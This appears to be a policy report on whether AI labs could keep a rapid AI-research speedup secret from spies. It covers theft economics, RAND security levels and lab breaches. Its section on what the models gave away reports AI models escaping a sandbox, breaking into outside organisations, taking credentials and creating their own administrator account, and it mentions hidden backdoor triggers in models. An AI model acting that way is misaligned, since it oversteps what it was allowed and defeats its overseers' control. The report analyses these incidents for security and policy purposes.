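A foreign intelligence service could act at once on an employee's report of a surge, without having to convince the public, whereas a regulator might take years. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, and that former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that foreign spies were already targeting American AI labs in July 2026. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) reported that US intelligence had warned in November that China was mobilising its government, private firms and citizens to steal advanced AI and chip technology.

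### How a surge changes the sums

A state that saw signs of a surge would value the leading company's models more highly. Stealing a model that can do AI research might let the state start a surge of its own, whereas stealing one that only writes good code would save it some money. Doing nothing would also look more dangerous, because a rival far enough ahead might develop weapons or defences that the state could not match. And the state would have less time to decide. If the leader moved at ten times the usual pace, each month of delay would add about nine months of ordinary progress to the gap.

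An invented example shows how this could change a spy agency's budget. Suppose a state would pay $200 million for each month it cuts from a rival's lead, about a sixteenth of what Anthropic spends on compute in a month. *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the fictional AI scenario AI 2027, gives costs for two kinds of operation the state could mount. A standard operation by a capable intelligence agency costs up to $10 million and uses about 100 people. A top-priority one costs up to $1 billion and uses about 1,000. Suppose the standard operation has a 10% chance of success and the top-priority one has a 50% chance.

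| Lead, in months of ordinary progress | Value of closing it | Expected result, standard operation | Expected result, top-priority operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.6 billion | Gain of $50 million | Loss of $700 million |
| 8 | $1.6 billion | Gain of $150 million | Loss of $200 million |
| 26 | $5.2 billion | Gain of $510 million | Gain of $1.6 billion |

The larger operation becomes the better choice once the lead passes about 12 months. In the spring of 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier. If the leader's progress then sped up tenfold and the follower's did not, the lead would pass 12 months in about two weeks and reach 26 months in two months.

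The state would not need to be sure the surge was real. If it saw a one-in-four chance of a surge, its expected lead after two months would be 12.5 months, which is just enough to justify the larger operation.

Different numbers would change the threshold, but the value of a theft would still grow with the lead, and its cost would not unless the company's security improved as fast as its models. The $200 million figure is probably too low. If a state valued a month of lead at what Anthropic pays for a month of compute, a one-month lead would justify the billion-dollar operation, so some agencies may not be waiting for a surge.

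### Weights, insights and news

Dean assumed that a frontier model's weights take up about 2 terabytes. A thief could copy that much in a month at six megabits per second, roughly the rate of a high-definition video stream. The thief would then have a working model, perhaps a more useful one than customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request.

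Stealing a model's weights also makes distillation easier, because the thief can see output probabilities that paying customers never receive. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warned that Chinese developers could use stolen models to train smaller, cheaper ones and get around limits on their chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to create them.

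But stolen weights quickly become outdated. Better algorithms and bigger training runs have together increased the effective compute behind frontier models more than tenfold a year, so a year-old copy is well behind. If progress were ten times faster, a stolen model would fall that far behind in about five weeks. The thief also needs enough chips to run many copies of it.

Insights take up much less data than model weights. Dean measured the theft of secrets by whether a spy could get one kilobyte of a company's ten most important kilobytes each month. He estimated that weights contain around a million times as much data as secrets, but his own figures imply about two billion times. A person could memorise a kilobyte, which is roughly 170 words.

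Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of an insight with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who stole this technique before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model their own country trained afterwards. Insights can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years, and a state needs skilled people to use them.

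An insight can be as small as one measurement, which a spy could pass on in one sentence. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe mismeasured graphite's absorption and concluded that it would not work. The German project had no published American result to check Bothe's against, and it turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since other German scientists traced the error to impurities in the graphite, but the army thought pure graphite would cost too much.

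News of a surge is even easier to get. In November 2026 any intelligence service could read in the press that METR had found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Such news can lead a government to spend more on its own AI, change its rules on chips, or approve a larger spying operation, even though it doesn't give the state a model or a method.

Public news about American models had already reached the top of China's intelligence service. In a September article, its head, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. The models' developers had announced them publicly, so his article shows that the ministry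 was paying attention but isn't evidence that it had spies inside the labs.

### The 2024 warning about Chinese espionage

In June 2024, a former OpenAI researcher made one of the best-known arguments for treating AI labs as espionage targets. In his worst case, China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, use them to start its own, and wipe out the American lead. But he thought labs needed to protect their insights sooner than their weights, because they were already working out the methods that would produce such a system. He estimated that stealing those methods would be worth at least as much to China as a tenfold increase in compute.

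He expected the labs to leak their key breakthroughs to China within one to two years. Keeping their secrets, he thought, would put them years ahead. He believed they could do this, because only a few dozen people need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms protect ideas that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. He thought that if China made stealing the model weights its top priority, even an intense private effort would probably not protect them, and that only a government project could.

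Chinese developers stayed within months of the American frontier, as he feared, but they got much of what they needed without spies. Some of it came from their own research, and US agencies say a great deal came from distilling American models. China has dismissed that accusation (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

If a company kept its newest models to itself during a surge, other countries would lose the ability to distill them just as American AI capabilities began to grow faster. Those countries would then have more reason to hack the company or recruit its staff.

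Work on unreleased models in 2025 reached a similar conclusion. An AI Frontiers essay argued that a country can stay close behind by copying public models but would have to steal internal ones "hot off the GPU racks" to reach the frontier. The Cipher Brief warned that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about American internal models than American officials. California has since begun to receive reports on internal use under SB 53, but the companies write these reports themselves.

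### From theft to sabotage

A state that could not catch up might try to hold the leader back. This is the central argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They argued that a state would not wait for a rival to use superintelligence against it, and that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects".

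The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The paper expects that states would start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally to strikes on data centres or wider hostilities. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Such a development would therefore alarm governments as well as attract thieves.

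A reader commenting on a critical essay pointed out that stealing weights is a kind of sabotage, because it also narrows the gap. For a state with plenty of chips, theft is usually the better choice, since it improves the state's own AI and is easier to keep quiet. A state with few chips gains less from a stolen model and has more reason to damage the project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggested in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models.

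Saboteurs could do lasting damage by corrupting an internal model that a company used to train its successors, because the flaw might pass to every later model. But in *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, doubted that sabotage could do more than delay a project, because developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably destroyed only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games about AI, players representing the US and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides, but MIRI's author had not seen it stop either.

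Better security at AI companies could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if these companies became very hard to hack, states would have few threats left to make other than missile attacks.

### Why a state might hold back

A state has to notice a surge before it can respond, and a software-only surge on existing chips would produce few changes visible by satellite. Kwon and Casper point out that a company's internal use of a model produces none of the user reports, independent tests and press coverage that follow a release. Counting chips is a poor substitute for this information. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 (AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025), even though China's AI industry was an obvious target for US intelligence.

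States could also mistake other activity for a surge. AI Frontiers gives the example of a country that stockpiles chips for a national cloud service while its rival concludes that the country is racing ahead. To tell the difference, the rival would need spies inside the project, and spies who can check on progress can usually steal something too. The company's government would be unable to tell whether they had come to check or to steal.

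Officials may see signs of a surge and not believe them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, noted that a government would need great confidence that AI was about to give its rival a decisive advantage before it risked a war. AI progress also tends to come in small steps, so no single step is clearly the moment to act. An analyst in Beijing who read that Anthropic might "imminently" reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration could reasonably have taken it as publicity for a share sale. These doubts discourage sabotage more than theft, because a one in four chance that the surge is real may justify spying but not an attack that could start a war.

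Some governments would rather build their own models. China's developers were months behind in 2026, and a government might expect to close a gap of that size without theft. It would also have reason to distrust a stolen model. Researchers showed in 2024 that a model could pass safety tests and still misbehave when it met a hidden trigger, and a thief could not easily rule out that the leading developer had planted such a trigger.

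Fear of retaliation would discourage sabotage more than theft. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 US policy document that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Theft carries less risk, since countries have long spied on each other without going to war over it. In the earlier example, adding $500 million to the expected cost to account for possible sanctions or retaliation would raise the lead threshold for the top-priority operation from 12 months to about 19. In a tenfold surge, the lead would pass 19 months in about five weeks.

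### Could a surge outrun the spies?

Dean expected a standard operation to take about a year and a top-priority one several years. A surge that lasted only a few months might therefore finish before a service starting from nothing had gained access. MIRI made a similar point about sabotage, warning that an intelligence explosion could move too fast for another state to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections allow months to years between the start of automated research and superintelligence, which they thought was plenty of time for disruption.

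An agency can also do much of the slow work in advance. Dean assumed that about five of the roughly 1,000 people with access to a leading American company's most important secrets were already leaking them to a foreign power. That rate, 0.5%, is in line with estimates for the Manhattan Project. The number is a guess, but an agency with even one such person in place could start copying insights on the first day of a surge. A short surge would therefore be much more likely to outrun an agency that began after reading the news than one that had prepared. China's spy chief was writing about Claude Mythos seven weeks before METR published its finding.

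Even a successful theft might not close the gap. If a company starts eight months ahead of a rival state and then progresses at ten times the usual pace for three months, its lead grows to 35 months of ordinary progress. If the state is by then using a model it stole at the end of the first month, it is still 20 months behind. To stay closer, it would have to steal again or use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

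A foreign intelligence service might get only one chance to steal a company's model weights. In Dean's scenario, China steals the weights of the leading American model in early 2027, and the US government finds out within a month and helps the company tighten its security. A service that expected to get only one copy would have a reason to wait until the company had a model that could do AI research on its own.

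## Thefts, break-ins and accidents: how well the labs have kept their secrets

A spy's opportunities depend on how well the company guards its weights. The usual measure of that security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in, and estimates which attackers could manage each one. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a company at each level could probably stop.

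### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the company does |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | Requires a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keeps weights only on servers, reviews its suppliers' security, pays outsiders to report flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Lets few people reach the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard |
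| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolates the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Trains and studies models on completely isolated networks |

SL4 corresponds to the operations Dean priced at up to $10 million, and SL5 to those priced at up to $1 billion. RAND thought the leading state groups could each carry out more than 100 of the cheaper operations every year.

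A company at SL2 has no planned defence against its own staff, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level. From SL3 upwards, a company has to assume that an attacker already has undetected access.

Keeping a model private makes some of these measures easier. RAND noted that commercial models are hard to isolate because they have to be online at all times. A thief who could otherwise copy a model's weights in a month would need about a year if hardware limited outgoing data to half a megabit per second. A company serving millions of customers could hardly accept such a limit, but one whose AI researchers worked entirely inside its own network might. Delaney and colleagues think stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and may be harder.

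But they also point out that AI systems doing AI research need wide access to a company's code, training systems and chips. Anyone who took control of one, or any system that misbehaved, could reach much more than a customer's chatbot can.

### Where the labs place themselves

No leading lab publishes a RAND security level for itself. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said this information was "not publicly stated anywhere" and gave a personal estimate instead. According to Delaney and colleagues, one reason to withhold some security details is that a public account of a company's defences against insiders could help a malicious insider. They recommend sending it to regulators in confidence.

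The companies' safety policies do set security targets. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted protections meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically target the company or the most sophisticated insiders. That puts its target at about SL3 or slightly lower. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades security on its own scale. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND directly. Its 2025 version recommended SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress, and SL4 for one that can fully automate a research team's work.

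Under Google's scheme, a company in the position METR described at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 would need SL3. That level should stop criminals, but RAND did not design it to stop a state. Google recommends stricter security only once AI can do all the research. By then a surge might be well under way, and foreign agencies would have had months to prepare.

A company that wanted to reach SL5 has had little detailed guidance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at a full standard, appeared only in 2026. It argues that AI developers need rules that are written for their own data centres and let researchers work productively.

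### What people have taken

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their latest work, and took details of how the company designed its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the police or the public, because no customer data had been stolen and executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024.

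Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to US prosecutors, he took more than 1,000 files, which covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. During that time, he was also setting up an AI company in China.

Google noticed one of Ding's uploads in December 2023, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It searched his past activity only after that, and found the main theft. The public heard about it in March 2024, when the FBI arrested him. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

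Neither the hacker nor Ding is known to have taken model weights. They took insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider harder to guard than weights. A competent security team missed Ding's copying for 19 months.

OpenAI reacted much faster in the autumn of 2026. On 30 September its staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company used its own AI models to trace the device's origin, then reported it to the FBI. Prosecutors say that an OpenAI engineer planted it, and that a camera the company had added to the room filmed him checking behind the television the following week. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and the case became public four days later. 凤凰网 reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

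Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that OpenAI dated the installation to about 28 September, two days before the discovery. The device's contents were encrypted. OpenAI saw no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, and the criminal complaint does not explain why he might have wanted the recordings. A recorder in that room could still have captured valuable information, such as release plans or a discussion of how well a new training method worked.

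### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded months earlier by four former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, revealed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers look for flaws and report them. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through sales, personnel and IT software supplied by other companies. Cathedral says they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

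Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but disputed the rest of the story. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*, the company said Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours covered only the successful part. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the threat to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible.

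Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He thought that the researchers had found a serious problem, that most companies struggle with it, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026). RAND expects a company at SL2 to review its suppliers' security, and one at SL3 to hold them to its own standard. Anthropic's business software seems to have fallen short of the SL3 requirement, though its model weights may have had other protection.

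Anthropic said Cathedral had not touched customers' messages, Claude's replies, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or the weights. That is compatible with Cathedral's account, which listed staff discussions of advanced models among the things it had access to. Those discussions matter most for confinement, because a spy with the same access might have learned that a surge had begun, or even how the company was achieving it, without obtaining a model. Anthropic has found no sign that anyone else used these routes.

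The company had already lost material through its own carelessness. On 31 March 2026, five days after Fortune reported the exposed drafts about Mythos Preview, Anthropic accidentally published the complete source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Digital Applied traces the leak to a file of about 60 megabytes left in a public software package, which anyone could download. Rivals learned how Anthropic builds the software around its model, but the file did not contain the model itself.

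### What the models gave away

AI models themselves caused some of the year's security accidents. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a pre-release model after the model escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A day later the company announced that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a cybersecurity test (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The two were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Fortune (2026) reported that the research model was the same one that had escaped from the sandbox.

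Outsiders therefore learned that OpenAI had a powerful unreleased model, and saw a demonstration of its hacking ability, without any employee leaking anything. The details came out slowly. By 31 July OpenAI had found that the models had reached more organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Almost four weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company could have anticipated the breach.

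Axios also reported that agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems during testing, along with credentials for several internal systems. In another run the same day, a different internal model used material those agents had left behind to give itself a new administrator account. OpenAI said the models were trying to finish their tests. But a thief would want the same access, and the incident shows that a lab can lose control of its internal credentials without an outside attacker.

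OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. After reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations, according to Fortune (2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incident dated from April, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A testing company called Irregular had run the tests on machines that both it and Anthropic wrongly believed were cut off from the internet, and neither firm noticed the mistake until extra monitoring revealed it. The machines were separate from Anthropic's internal systems, so the incidents put no weights or research at risk. The public learned mainly that the internal research model existed and could break into a real organisation.

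In June an OpenAI agent also broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

### How long each incident took to come out

| Incident | Began | Company knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
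| Ding's copying at Google | May 2022 | December 2023 | March 2024 |
| Hacker in OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 |
| Anthropic's models entering outside organisations | April 2026 | July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Recorder at OpenAI, as prosecutors allege | About 28 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 |

The delays range from about two weeks to 22 months. In Ding's case, most of the delay passed before the company noticed, while OpenAI knew about the hacker for over a year and chose not to say so. The 2026 incidents became public faster, perhaps because security teams have improved or because people now pay more attention to AI companies. But four cases are too few to establish a trend, and any 2026 incidents that take a long time to discover would not be public yet.

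Arrests exposed Ding and the alleged recorder, Cathedral publicised its own break-in, and a newspaper found sources for the 2023 intrusion. A foreign agency that copied a model's weights would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and the company might too, so the theft might never become public.

### What the missing theft is worth

RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which outsiders irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. A year later an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Both developers had already shared the weights outside the company, which a company trying to contain a surge would avoid.

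By early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of a leading lab's private frontier model. This is only limited evidence of good security, because RAND found that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before being discovered. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies have all suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

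The lack of news about stolen frontier models is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that someone has already stolen one. The lack of news would lower that estimate to 11% if half of all such thefts became public, but only to 18% if one in ten did.

The behaviour of Chinese developers is better evidence. Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba would have had little need to collect millions of Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic alleges, if they could run Claude themselves. They also stayed months behind on tests they could not prepare for. This makes it unlikely that any of them had a current American model's weights in the first half of 2026. It is weaker evidence against theft by an intelligence service, which might keep a stolen model for its own hacking or research and never share it with a company that publishes its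 work.

New reporting rules will bring some incidents to light sooner. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice sets a limit of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. These reports go to officials, however. SB 53 also treats stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign state might not qualify.

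Stock market rules go further, requiring a listed company to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The US attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety. The rule has applied to Anthropic only since it went public. It also doesn't help when a company hasn't discovered a theft, and Google took 19 months to discover Ding's.

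## How long confinement could last: the cases compared

In most of the cases so far, something got out. News usually leaked within weeks, and rivals needed two to four months to match a model on general tests. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading lab's private weights. The delays in this table are measured from different starting points, because outsiders rarely learn when a company first had something to keep secret.

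| What got out | Case | How it got out | Delay | Did the company want to keep it in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic's mathematician announced it | 5 days after the proof | No |
| News | Price of Anthropic's SpaceX contract | SpaceX's prospectus | 14 days after the deal's announcement | Anthropic had left the price out |
| News | Existence of Mythos Preview | Careless website setting | 30 days after staff got the model | Yes, until the launch |
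| News | Speed of Anthropic's research | METR, by invitation | Up to 113 days | Only the evidence and methods |
| Insights | Google's AI chip and software files | Theft by an engineer | At once, though Google took 19 months to notice | Yes |
| Weights | Meta's LLaMA | Someone posted them online | About a week after Meta shared them | Yes, beyond approved researchers |
| Use of a model | Mythos Preview | Outsiders guessed its location | 42 days after staff got the model | Yes |
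| Use of a model | Models of the Mythos class | Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale | 15 weeks after staff got Mythos Preview | For a time, citing safety |
| Ability to match | GPT-5.5 and the early Mythos Preview | OpenAI's own research | About 8 weeks after Anthropic's staff got the model | Only the methods |
| Ability to match | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 | Moonshot's research, perhaps with distillation | 64 days after release | Only the methods |
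| Ability to match | DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview | DeepSeek's research | 130 days after release | Only the methods |

The table makes secrecy look harder than it is, because it can't include secrets that companies have kept. Also, none of the companies in it was trying to hide a surge for a year.

The 113 days from 15 July to 5 November are the best measure of how long news of a real speedup stayed inside Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's findings became public on 5 November, although Amodei had described the speedup without figures in September.

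Anthropic was less sure about the speedup in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of its August risk report put the speedup at just under a factor of two and added that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Outsiders could not have worked this out from the public models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that those models alone were compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The steady acceleration showed up only when METR added the internal models.

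### Which forces are quick, and which would weaken

Mistakes, break-ins and publicity work within days, and distillers can turn to a new model within a day of its release.

Most of the other things that could end confinement take months. Gossip, a rival's training run and a recruit's change of jobs each take two or three months, and sometimes more. A listed company's next periodic report or METR's next visit could be up to six months away.

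Shortages of money, chips and power take a year or more to matter, since Anthropic's cash alone could last 16 to 31 months. A spying operation that starts from nothing also takes a year or more, but an agency with someone already in place could begin on the first day.

The company could reduce gossip and poaching by relying on AI staff, delay facing investors by holding cash, and end distillation of its best models by no longer releasing them. Even if it did all three, a supplier could still take back its chips.

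Rivals would continue their own research, and foreign spies would have more reason to attack. Accidents might also become more common because many more AI agents would be working inside the company's systems.

### The arithmetic of a lead

A company's lead during a surge depends on how far ahead it started, how fast it progresses and how long the surge lasts. Suppose a leader starts 3 months ahead and progresses at 4 times the normal pace for 6 months, while a follower keeps the normal pace. Each month of the surge adds 3 months to the gap, which grows to 3 + (4 − 1) × 6 = 21 months of normal progress.

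A theft erases the original 3-month lead and resets the gap to zero on the day the thief has the model running. If that happens at month 4 and the thief then progresses at twice the normal pace, the leader pulls ahead by 2 months of progress in each remaining month, and the gap at month 6 is only 4 months.

A rival can also reach the same surge independently. If it is 3 months behind, it reaches the leader's starting point at month 3 and speeds up in the same way, so the gap stops growing then. The next table gives the gap at month 6 in each situation, in months of normal progress, and assumes that a thief moves at half the leader's pace.

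| Leader's pace | Follower keeps the normal pace | Rival starts its own surge at month 3 | Thief has the weights at month 2 | At month 4 | At month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 times | 21 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 times | 57 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

A late theft closes more of the gap at month 6 than an early one, but a single theft doesn't close it for long. At 4 times the normal pace, the thief is 3 months behind again after six weeks, and at 10 times, after 18 days. A thief without enough chips to use the model for research would fall behind even faster.

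The usual measure of lag, used by Raschka and others, would hide most of this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of two competing AI powers, calls this measure the calendar lag and separates it from the gap in ability. For the follower that keeps the normal pace, the calendar lag at month 6 is 4.5 months if the leader has doubled its pace, 5.3 months at 4 times the pace and 5.7 months at 10 times. The calendar lag alone would therefore barely distinguish a modest surge from an extreme one, although the gap in ability is more than six times as large in the extreme case.

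These calculations hold each company's pace constant, which is too simple, partly because followers learn more when there is more to copy. In Gan's model, knowledge that spreads from the leader closes about 11% of the gap in ability every month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. A follower six months behind would then need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. With the spread of knowledge set to zero, the same equations give about 20 months, so keeping its insights from spreading would give the leader about 8 more months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan chose the inputs to match a scenario and didn't measure them, so the comparison between the cases is more useful than any one number.

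A surge that feeds itself would also speed up. In Gan's takeoff, AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to beating top human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed, but the leader is only halfway after 15. On that curve, a thief who copied the weights at month 12 would get a model 29% of the way, and one who waited until month 17 would get a model 75% of the way. Spies who expect a single chance could more than double the progress they captured by waiting those five months. Christiano, Kokotajlo's critic in 2019, now worries about this kind of theft, and argued in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that China could steal the most powerful system in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

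### How fast would a surge run?

Measured speeds are still far below the tenfold case. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models.

Forecasts differ mainly over whether the feedback loop will take hold. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden of Forethought gave odds implying that, in a software intelligence explosion, progress over a year would have about a 40% chance of averaging less than 3 times the normal pace, a 40% chance of averaging 3 to 10 times and a 20% chance of averaging more than 10 times.

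The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts after METR's study. The scenario describes a takeoff lasting about a year, from AI that does all the coding to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

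In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's findings that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the boldest version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. By 10 November they thought the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If both happen in 2027, they will be less than a year apart.

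Forecasts of when AI will produce a superhuman researcher differ by more than a year, depending on the method. A model filtered to match METR's estimate puts it in February 2027, and a simple extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research puts it between July and September of that year. A trend in how productive staff say AI makes them points to mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year.

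Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is much more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. By an explosion, Erdil meant something like ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace. He still doubts that a fixed pool of compute could support it, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

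Another limit is the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He shows that progress can't approach infinite speed unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, and he expects faster-than-exponential growth to end once it can shrink no further. A company that needed a fresh three-month training run for each generation would get four generations a year. It could progress faster only by making each step bigger or by improving its models without retraining them from scratch.

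Developers might also slow the loop deliberately. At the end of November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to build the next one, and said Anthropic would experiment with a 14-day wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the longer wait would delay the superhuman researcher by about two months and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. If the leader adopted the longer wait alone, it could lose its whole lead over American rivals that are a month or two behind, but a rule that bound them all would leave their order unchanged.

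### An estimate for each sense of confinement

None of these forecasters estimated how long confinement would last. The ranges below are this report's own judgement, based on the cases and arithmetic above. They apply only if a surge happens, and they assume the following.

- The leader moves at about 4 times the normal pace, which falls within the middle band of the Forethought forecast.
- It is a listed American company with finances like Anthropic's. It tries to keep the surge quiet and sells only weaker models.
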